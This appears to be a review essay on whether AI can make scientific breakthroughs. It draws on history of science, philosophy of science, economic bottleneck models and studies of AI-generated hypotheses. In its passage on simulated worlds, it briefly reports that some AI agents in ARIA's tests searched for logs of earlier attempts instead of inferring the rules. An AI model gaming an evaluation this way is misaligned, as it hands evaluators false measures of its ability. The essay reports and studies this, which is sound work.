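Patel's historical argument is mostly about persistence. Patel made it in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast after interviewing Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing. Patel was responding to people who expect AI to be especially good at science because experiments can check scientific claims. Patel objects that checking a major theory can take decades or centuries, and that in the meantime the evidence may favour the wrong theory.

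In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the sun. If it does, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year as the Earth moves, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody could see a shift, which counted against the idea, but the stars were just too far away. Friedrich Bessel made the first successful measurement of parallax in 1838.

In 1543, Copernicus revived the idea that the Earth circles the sun. According to Patel, his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. It wasn't simpler either. Ptolemy had accounted for the planets' uneven speeds by measuring their motion from an off-centre point, the equant. Copernicus disliked the equant and needed extra small circles to replace it. His theory did explain, without any special assumption, why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. It also implied that Venus should have phases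 like the moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. Tycho Brahe's rival model, in which the sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the sun, implied the same phases. Astronomers rejected Brahe's model before they had seen parallax, the apparent shift of the stars as the Earth moves, which wasn't observed until 1838.

Historians would correct some of Patel's account. Owen Gingerich, in *'Crisis' versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), compared sixteenth-century tables of planetary positions with modern calculations. He found errors of about the same size in the Ptolemaic and Copernican tables, so the Copernican ones were not clearly worse. Astronomers also had better evidence well before Bessel's in 1838, so the wait was shorter than Patel suggests. Kepler's tables of 1627, which used elliptical orbits round the sun, were far more accurate than anything earlier, and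 in the 1720s James Bradley discovered that stars appear to trace small yearly loops because the Earth is moving. However, Patel's argument needs only the fact that Kepler and Galileo sided with Copernicus before any of this evidence existed.

The second case involves Uranus and Mercury, which both strayed from their predicted paths. To explain why Uranus had strayed in the early nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's theory was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory allows. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity accounted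 for the discrepancy in 1915.

Le Verrier had used the same reasoning to predict Neptune and Vulcan, and he couldn't have known from the data that it would fail the second time. Patel adds that a Newtonian could reasonably have kept explaining away the failure to find Vulcan for a long time. The planet might be too small to see without a bigger telescope, or dust might be hiding it. Either guess, if correct, would have been a triumph for Newton's theory.

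In the third case, better measurements made a good idea look worse. William Prout suggested in 1815 that the atomic weights of the elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Many of them nearly are, but chlorine came out at 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impurities, but no chemical process removed any. They then tried allowing multiples of half hydrogen's weight, but more precise measurements gave 35.46. Jean Stas, a Belgian chemist who had begun with great confidence in Prout's idea, concluded in 1860 that it was an illusion. The explanation, found about a century after Prout's suggestion, is that chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of an element that differ in weight and that 19th-century chemists couldn't separate. About 76% of chlorine atoms weigh roughly 35 and 24% roughly 37, so the average is about 35.5. An AI rewarded for fitting the measurements of 1860 would have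 learned to drop Prout's hypothesis.

Prout's defenders may not have achieved anything by holding out. Scientists discovered isotopes mainly through research on radioactivity, which would probably have revealed them anyway. The case shows that a roughly correct idea can look refuted for decades, but not that defending it stubbornly brings the answer sooner.

Patel concludes that developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train AI to make big conceptual breakthroughs. He also concludes that a community of AI scientists would need members with their own strong biases, some of whom would keep unpopular lines of research alive for decades.

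### Duhem, Kuhn, Lakatos and Polanyi

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Newton's theory predicts the path of Uranus only together with other assumptions, for example that astronomers know all the large planets and that their telescopes are accurate. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the other assumptions is false. The list of planets turned out to be wrong in the case of Uranus, and the theory in the case of Mercury. Duhem thought that physicists choose between such possibilities by what he called good sense.

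The search for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves, shows how much room experimental results leave for judgement. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect any effect of the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz defended the ether theory by proposing that objects moving through the ether become shorter, by exactly enough to hide the effect. Nielsen says in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that Michelson believed in the ether until he died. Einstein's special relativity uses Lorentz's equations but interprets them differently. Most physicists had accepted Einstein's interpretation well before about 1940, when measurements showed that fast-moving particles called muons decay more slowly, as relativity predicts.

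Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, concludes from this kind of ambiguity that AI systems for science will always need human judgement. Duhem's argument doesn't go that far. People face the same ambiguity, so someone or something has to use judgement, but Duhem gives no reason why it must be a person.

Thomas Kuhn asked what this judgement consists of in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), which lists five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can accept all five and still prefer different theories, because they weigh the qualities differently or disagree about what counts as simple. For example, Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in how it explained the planets' backward motion, but not in the number of circles it used.

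To turn Kuhn's list into a reward for an AI scientist, a developer would have to give each quality a weight, and scientists have never agreed on the weights. Kuhn didn't regard this disagreement as a defect, because if everyone weighed the qualities the same way, the whole field would switch theories at once, or refuse to, and nobody would explore the alternative. Patel's wish for AI scientists with different biases is similar to Kuhn's view.

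Patel took the story of Prout from the work of Imre Lakatos, who tried to say when persistence is reasonable. In Lakatos's account, scientists work within a research programme, which has a core that they refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and surrounding assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures. However, Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so the distinction works well in hindsight, but scientists can't use it to determine when to stop.

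Patel's story of the stubborn Newtonian also closely follows one that Lakatos invented to illustrate his theory. Lakatos chose cases that suited his account, so the history and the philosophy are less independent than they look.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, held that much scientific judgement is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words, just as they can recognise a face without being able to say how. Scientists pass it on by working together. Govindan Rangarajan, who directs the Indian Institute of Science, says in the conversation with Hassabis that students usually learn taste from their PhD supervisors. Krenn and Champion ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to find out what makes an idea interesting. Leading scientists rated more than 4,000 AI-generated ideas for interest, and Krenn and Champion still can't explain the ratings.

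Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for a programmer who has to write down rules, but a smaller one for machine learning, which recognises faces very well without anyone having explained how. However, it needs examples. Photographs of faces are plentiful, while physics has had only a handful of changes on the scale of relativity.

### Whether AI needs the taste of a Copernicus

Most scientists never have to decide whether to abandon a theory like Newton's. Kuhn called their usual work puzzle-solving within an accepted framework, and AI could do much of it without overturning anything. Nielsen mentions that the size of AlphaFold's advance shocked structural biologists. Patel accepts that AI can succeed in the same way, by fitting a model to existing measurements, when scientists want a local answer such as the shape of one protein.

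Much of the historical argument therefore applies only to a small part of science, although that part has had large effects. Ordinary research still requires persistence, though less of it. For example, after one failed trial, a drug company has to decide whether the drug doesn't work or the trial enrolled the wrong patients.

Taste may also be a skill that AI can learn from past results. A biologist who guesses well has seen many experiments succeed and fail, and a model could learn from far more of them than any person could. Krenn and Champion describe an early attempt to compute something similar in cooking. IBM's Chef Watson scored recipes for novelty, using Bayesian surprise, and for predicted pleasantness, using data on how people rate flavours. It then searched for recipes that scored well on both, and chefs judged many of the results new and good.

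Unlike cooks, who can taste a new dish the same day, scientists may wait years to learn whether an idea was good. Published papers are also a biased record to learn from, because journals print far fewer failures than successes. Rangarajan warns that training on many people's ratings averages out their opinions, and suggests that a master scientist should train a model one-to-one, as they would an apprentice. Hassabis expects AI systems will have to do experiments themselves to acquire taste.

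Nielsen's deeper doubt is that taste learned from past successes may fail where scientists get stuck, since they already apply what worked before. Newton seems to have worked as carefully on alchemy as on astronomy, but his alchemy failed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more optimistic. According to *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay on AI and scientific institutions, he sees only about a 5% chance that skills learned on checkable tasks won't carry over fully to tasks that are hard to check.

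If attempts are cheap enough, AI may not need much taste. Ten times as many tests make up for a tenfold lower hit rate, and more attempts might also make up for poor judgement about which ideas to persist with. Nobody could have known in advance whether to look for Vulcan or for a new theory of gravity, and Nielsen concludes that science has to pursue both. Each option takes up a scientist's career when people do the work, but a laboratory could assign one AI agent to search for the planet, another to consider dust and a third to rethink gravity, and keep all three going for as long as it pays for the computing.

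But agents that are copies of one model may not think very differently. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* quotes Karpathy's remark from October 2025 that a model asked ten times to reflect on a book chapter gives the same answer every time. Models have improved since then, and developers can instruct agents to take different positions, but an agent may not hold an assigned position through years of bad results. Inexpensive AI reasoning makes it easier to keep pursuing a theory, but the agents would compete for the same telescopes, and somebody would still have to decide which theory to test physically next.

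Finally, human taste is not very reliable. Michelson and Lorentz never gave up the ether, and Henri Poincaré, who came very close to special relativity, still misunderstood part of it in 1909. Nielsen suspects that their expertise got in the way. Einstein's stubbornness helped him with relativity but hindered him with quantum mechanics. Patel's cases are famous because persistence eventually succeeded, or would have, but nobody has counted the forgotten scientists who persisted with bad ideas.

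Nielsen makes a related point about anomalies. In the 1990s some physicists noticed that the Pioneer spacecraft were not quite where they should have been and wondered whether general relativity was wrong. The accepted explanation is that the craft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in the other. Nielsen guesses that 99.9% of apparent exceptions to a theory have similarly ordinary explanations. If that is right, an AI that always trusted the existing theory would be correct 999 times in 1,000 but would miss the one anomaly that leads to a major discovery. Whether it did better than human scientists would depend on how often they recognise such anomalies, which nobody has measured.

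### The 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI can make a discovery of this kind. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He offered this as a test of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of people. In February 2026 he said that existing systems couldn't pass it and that he expected one to pass in a few years. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test that also covers other known breakthroughs.

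General relativity would be hard to discover for a system that learns by reducing its errors. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in *LLMs can't jump* that Newton's theory had almost no errors left to reduce. Physicists had confirmed one of its central assumptions, that an object's weight is proportional to its inertia, to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which shifted by 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted. That is less than a ten-millionth of the angle Mercury covers in a century. Zahavy expects that an AI trying to compress the data would add a hypothetical planet like Vulcan and leave Newton's theory alone.

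Einstein was motivated instead by a contradiction between special relativity, which doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light, and Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly. Zahavy thinks that an AI could spot this contradiction, much as it spots a bug in code, and could derive the final equations if given Einstein's starting assumptions. But he calls language models "structurally incapable" of inventing those assumptions, which is a strong claim to rest on one historical case. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* suggests more cautiously that there is little training signal for such leaps, rather than none.

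General relativity also fits Patel's argument less well than Copernicus's theory does. Einstein took eight years to find the theory, but he could check it against Mercury's orbit as soon as he had nearly the right equations. His 1913 draft failed to explain the orbit, but the new version in November 1915 succeeded. A major theory can be very hard to think of and still quick to check if scientists have already recorded an anomaly that it should explain.

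The 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds. Zahavy dates Einstein's central insight, that acceleration mimics gravity, to 1907, when Einstein was writing a review article. Einstein published the idea in that review and developed it in a 1911 paper. Both could be in the training data of a model trained on the physics of the time, so it would start with part of the leap already made. A cut-off at the start of 1907 would better test whether AI can make the leap itself.

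Several groups have tried versions of the test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on an article in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that an independent researcher trained on texts from before 1900. The researcher gave it observations that had puzzled physicists, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of a light quantum. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

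Developers also find it hard to keep later knowledge out. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion weights, trained on text from before 1931, and describe such models as "contamination-free by construction". But 张 reports that the team found that its model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, because old documents can carry wrong dates and digitising them can introduce errors. A pass would therefore be suspect unless the developers had checked the training text very carefully. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's leading models train on, and the model might fail because it is weak in general.

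Simulated worlds avoid leaks from history because researchers can invent laws that no book contains. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave an AI model many artificial solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model learned something about the orbits but arrived at different laws of gravity for different systems, all of them wrong. Britain's research agency has tested newer AI agents in worlds with hidden rules. ARIA (2026) reports that in early runs some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules.

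To test for taste, examiners would have to make the model commit to one theory, or to a short list, before anyone checked its work against the answer. ARIA ran each model three times in each world of one benchmark and counted the best run. That is a fair way to measure whether a model can find the rules, but the scorer, who knows the answer, chooses which run counts. In the 1911 test, a model could write ten thousand theories of gravity and a physicist could search through them and find general relativity, but the physicist would then have supplied the taste.

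*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the possibility that AI will pass tests like these and still produce no comparable advance in real physics. The undiscovered theories might be too complicated for anyone to find, or impossible to test with any experiment that people can build. Better taste would then do little to help, because the obstacle would lie partly in physics itself.

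## Economic models of research with one slow step

Economists can treat slow tests and scarce judgement alike, even though these two obstacles differ. They ask how much of a project's time or cost the slow step takes up, then work out what happens to the whole project if AI speeds up everything else.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose a drug project takes 100 weeks. Scientists spend 60 of them reading, planning, writing code and analysing data, and 40 waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.6 weeks. The experiments still take 40, so the whole project takes 40.6 weeks, about 2.5 times faster than before.

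In general, let f be the share of project time that AI handles and k the number of times faster it does that share. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − f for the part AI doesn't touch and f/k for the part it does, so the speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. The values below are illustrative.

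| Share of time AI handles (f) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When f is 0.6, making AI infinitely fast instead of 100 times faster adds almost nothing to the overall speedup. Raising f to 0.95 while AI stays 100 times faster makes research about 17 times faster overall. Once AI is fast, increasing the share of research it can speed up therefore matters more than making it faster still. Surveys of how much time AI saves scientists give some idea of the real values.

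The formula describes a single project whose steps happen one after another. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow can work on other projects, so its total output may rise by more than 2.5 times if it has the equipment to run more experiments.

It also assumes that AI can do its share of the work as well as people can. *Does AI speed up research?*, a post by Iyer and another research assistant, describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that drops this assumption. Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the low branches. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth. Iyer concludes that the slow step for now is taste rather than testing.

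### How far ideas can make up for missing tests

To forecast output as well as time, economists use a production function, an equation that gives the output from each combination of inputs. A common version has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. With two equally important inputs, ideas (I) and tests (T), output is

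Y = (½I^ρ + ½T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the equation simplifies to

Y = 2 ÷ (1/I + 1/T).

One unit of each input gives one unit of output. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 while testing stays the same, output becomes 2 ÷ (0.01 + 1), or about 1.98. Even an infinite supply of ideas would only double output. Amdahl's law gives the same answer for f = 0.5 and k = 100, because both formulas use the same kind of average.

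The result depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output after a hundredfold rise in ideas |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 10 |
| Infinite (ideas can fully replace tests) | 50.5 |

Some evidence supports an elasticity near 0.5. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites estimates that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor made for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The elasticity was below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. However, Jones and Ahmadpoor compared teams with different people, and replacing an experiment with a machine may be easier or harder than replacing one colleague with another.

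He also points to the automation of arithmetic. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take an economist a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

### Moving money to the slow step

The example above holds testing fixed, but Benjamin Jones models a laboratory that chooses how to divide a fixed budget between ideas and tests. Suppose it starts by spending half on each, and ideas then become 100 times cheaper. To maximize output, the laboratory buys about 18 times as many ideas and uses most of the savings to run 82% more tests. Output rises to 3.3 times its original level, compared with 1.98 times when testing is fixed. As the price of ideas approaches zero, output approaches 4 times its original level, compared with 2 times when testing is fixed.

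For research as a whole, he uses official figures in which about two thirds of spending goes on people. If machines became infinitely productive at everything machines already do, research would progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings and materials, research would progress 1.44 times as fast.

Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over people's tasks. If machines were infinitely productive, automating 25% of those tasks would make progress 4 times faster, and automating 90% would make it 225 times faster. Even then, AI would have to take over about half of human researchers' tasks to make progress ten times faster. Benjamin Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

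The 225-fold increase in productivity assumes that a laboratory can buy 15 times as much human work on the remaining tasks at today's wages. After 90% automation, those tasks are the ones that used to take one fifteenth of the budget. Removing every other obstacle makes research 15 times more productive, and spending the whole budget on the remaining tasks multiplies that by another 15. One laboratory might be able to hire that many more technicians, but laboratories could hardly all do the same at once for experienced cancer biologists.

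### Better ideas and fewer tests

These models count ideas without asking how good they are. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, build quality in. They divide research into four stages and multiply the productivity of each:

scientific productivity = α × β × γ × δ.

In the main example, a team wants a drug that binds to a faulty protein. Here, α is the chance that the team comes up with a question in a given period, and β measures how well it combines existing knowledge into an idea, such as a type of molecule to search. The chance that a molecule it picks for testing will work is γ, and each scientist can run δ tests.

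With a hit rate of γ, the team needs 1/γ tests on average to find a molecule that works. A tenfold higher hit rate therefore cuts the expected number of tests to a tenth, but each test takes as long as before.

Because the stages multiply, doubling any one of them doubles productivity. Agrawal and colleagues warn about bottlenecks, but their equation predicts much larger gains from AI than the harmonic average above. The main limit on those gains is that γ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so a team that starts at 1% can gain at most a hundredfold, and it still has to run at least one test. They also assume that every test gives the right result. With assays as noisy as those in the five-centre drug study, a team would have to repeat its hits, and the gain would be smaller.

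The chapter develops a theory and doesn't estimate how much AI has raised any of the four numbers. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help most with choosing designs in data-rich fields such as biology, and less in theoretical physics, where it has fewer anomalies to learn from. They assume, rather than derive from the model, that human judgement will remain indispensable for roughly the next ten years.

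They do cite one useful piece of evidence about spending. After AlphaFold arrived, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to validate and interpret its predictions. So at least some laboratories put more people on the slow step when prediction became easier.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones of Stanford (not Benjamin Jones of Northwestern) and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Machines can fully replace people within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another (they set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3), so the scarcest tasks, or weak links, hold back total output.

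Even extreme automation has small effects if it is limited to a few tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, estimated at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20% at an elasticity of 0.3.

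Growth can still accelerate because new ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. To estimate the strength of this feedback, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They combined these estimates with official economic data to calculate how much faster machines had improved at their tasks than people had at theirs. They then projected the economy forward in two cases.

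| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075, up from 2% | Over 6% a year by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

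These figures come from a March 2026 draft that Jones and Tonetti call preliminary, and they have changed between versions. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, quote output 19% above trend after 40 years.

The slow case depends on an uncertain estimate, reported by ChatGPT, of how quickly tasks moved to machines. When Jones and Tonetti halved that rate, their lower bound on the lead of machines over people in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They have better evidence that the elasticity is below 1. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as it should if cheap computing can't easily replace other things.

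The model also doesn't treat laboratory work separately. In the model, research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so automating factories and offices automates research to the same degree. The forecast therefore can't show what happens if AI automates hypotheses quickly and cell assays slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives a research example closer to the argument about taste. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

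Critics mostly accept the models' logic but dispute their inputs. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, based on an expectation that automation will arrive earlier than even in the fast case. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the two groups' disagreement to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

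### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei accepts that bottlenecks exist but doubts that they will stay as tight as they are. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be, meaning how much extra intelligence would help with a given task and how soon. He lists five things that would limit them:

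- Time: cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity: some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People: laws, trial rules and habits slow things down, sometimes for good reason.
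- Physical law: nothing travels faster than light, for example.

All five could fit into the 1 − f of the speed-up formula. Amodei disagrees with the idea that AI only does the other part. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents new experimental methods. Given time, it might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires a study in live animals, or make trials cheaper.

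He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Agrawal and colleagues quote his resulting prediction that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

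His reasons are that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, that many began as small projects with little money, and that most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. He also argues that many could have come years earlier. His example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system. He writes that scientists had known about this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

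The history of CRISPR supports him less than he suggests. Researchers noticed the odd repeated DNA in 1987 but didn't propose that it was part of an immune system until 2005, after sequencing enough viruses to find matching fragments. Experiments confirmed it in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. More intelligence might have shortened the last step, but the data didn't exist for much of those 25 years. Repeated success by the same people could also partly reflect their funding and equipment.

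Others find Amodei too cautious. An online reply, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, questions how anyone could be confident that an AI much smarter than the one he describes could not get around most of these limits.

### More researchers, less growth from each

Adding researchers has already been tried on a large scale, with disappointing results. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an output by the number of researchers working to improve it. The density of computer chips has long doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to the summary *Ideas are getting harder to find*, research effort in the US economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen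 41-fold, or by 5.1% a year.

At that rate, a one-off 2.5-fold speed-up would make up for about 18 years of decline. The benefit might run out sooner, because faster research would also use up the easier discoveries faster. AI would have to keep improving research to sustain high growth.

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, which is a demanding standard because doubling the transistors on a modern chip adds billions, while a doubling in 1971 added a few thousand. Agrawal and colleagues note that, measured by each researcher's absolute contribution, research productivity in the chip industry could have risen.

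Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. In four decades of US company data, they find that patents per unit of research spending have risen, and that companies whose patenting grows faster still see faster growth in labour productivity. The productivity growth that patents don't explain has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since companies may have begun to patent smaller ones, but the steady link between patenting and productivity growth makes that less likely to fully explain the rise in patents per unit of spending.

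If Fort and colleagues are right, the slow step may come after research is finished. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American policy organisation EIG, suggests that new methods now spread more slowly from leading companies to the rest, and that an ageing population and regulation may also hold back growth. In that case, AI could produce many good discoveries without much effect on living standards for some time.

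### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The 100-week drug project shows how much the total time depends on what happens to the slow step. Suppose, again for illustration, that its 40 weeks of experiments consist of ten four-week tests done one after another, and that AI cuts the other 60 weeks to 0.6 in every case.

| What happens to testing | Weeks of testing | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
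| Nothing changes | 40 | 40.6 | 2.5 |
| Better selection cuts ten tests to four | 16 | 16.6 | 6.0 |
| More money lets the laboratory run tests two at a time | 20 | 20.6 | 4.9 |
| A new method cuts each test to one week | 10 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| All of these | 2 | 2.6 | 38 |

The first row is the simple weak-link forecast, and Amodei expects something closer to the last row. Different assumptions about how fast AI can think don't explain the gap, since even an infinitely fast AI would raise the first row's figure only from 2.46 to 2.5.

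Some of the wait for a test result comes from biology, such as the time a tumour takes to return after treatment, and some comes from queues, paperwork and manual work that people could reduce. New methods can shorten even the biological wait if they measure something that appears earlier than the outcome itself. Forecasts that assume the slow step will stay equally slow are therefore probably right about the next year or two, but less likely to be right about the next twenty.

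The value of better selection depends on how often a field's tests already succeed. A team that needs 100 tests for each success has a lot to gain, while one that already succeeds half the time can at most halve its testing.

Spending helps most when tests don't depend on one another. A company can screen two sets of molecules at once if it buys a second robot, but it can't choose the dose for a large trial until a smaller one has finished. The money also has to be spent on the slow step. A laboratory can move its budget from analysis to experiments fairly easily, whereas a government that funds computing and laboratories through separate programmes may keep buying more of whichever is already plentiful.

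## Experiments on whether AI can tell good hypotheses from bad

If AI could pick the hypotheses most likely to succeed, laboratories would need fewer slow tests. Most experiments on this ability compare AI's choices with scientists' opinions or with what scientists later publish. A few compare AI's choices with measured results, which usually cost more to collect but show whether a prediction was right.

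### What scientists thought of AI's hypotheses

In the largest study, scientists judged AI's answers to questions from their own research. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. About 88% were in biology or medicine, and the rest were in social science or chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. Bao and colleagues then gave 26 models only the puzzle and the background, and asked each model for as many hypotheses as the paper contained.

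Each paper's authors received five of these AI hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and 25,139 sets of ratings remained after Bao and colleagues removed careless answers.

The models almost never predicted that something would have no effect. Human researchers rarely made such predictions, called null hypotheses, either, proposing one in only 0.8% of papers. But every model proposed them far less often, and in 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had proposed one, none of the 26 models did. The models still proposed fewer than the researchers when given more of the paper or allowed to search the web.

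Bao and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, since journals publish few negative results. Training models to please their users could also contribute, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AI, because the human researchers had preliminary results and years of experience to draw on, and some may have settled on "no effect" after seeing their data.

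AI did better on diversity. Models that answer straight away tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same puzzle, but reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as the authors'. Bao and colleagues measured variety by converting each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, but this method can't reliably distinguish a new mechanism from a new topic.

The scientists were cautious. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, they were 0.31 points more willing to pursue it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those as less novel. Highly cited scientists were slightly less willing to pursue AI's hypotheses, even when they rated them as highly as others did. The scientists all knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so some of this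 reluctance may have been about AI in general.

Bao and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in published work. They searched the abstracts of nearly 39 million medical and social science papers from 2010 to 2025 for statements that something had no effect or made no difference. About three quarters of the abstracts contained none. That share had been falling, perhaps because of reforms that encourage scientists to report negative results, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It rose more in medicine, where researchers use AI more. Medical papers also became more varied for a short time, then more similar.

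The timing is suggestive, but the data don't show which authors used AI or what they used it for. Bao and colleagues tested one innocent explanation, that AI removes negative statements when it polishes writing. They had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the proportion of null statements stayed the same.

### AI as a judge of ideas

Many AI scientists use a language model as a judge to rate ideas, so that the system can discard the weak ones. Bao and colleagues gave three such judges the same instructions as human scientists. On every question, the correlation between each judge's ratings and the scientists' was 0.35 or lower, so the judges accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists were often harsh. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely helped.

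Two of the judges also rated the authors' hypotheses, and both scored the AI hypotheses as more novel. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' 4.36. All three judges date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Other researchers have found similar faults. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models rarely call an idea "not novel" and look for some novelty even when there is none. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six models as judges of novelty and found that small changes to the instructions greatly changed their accuracy. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that judges tend to choose "medium" novelty even when their reasoning resembles a person's. To correct this, the researchers estimated novelty from the model's internal activity while it reasoned, then gave the model that estimate before it answered. This improved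 its judgements by 22.30%, so the model may have had better information than its final ratings showed.

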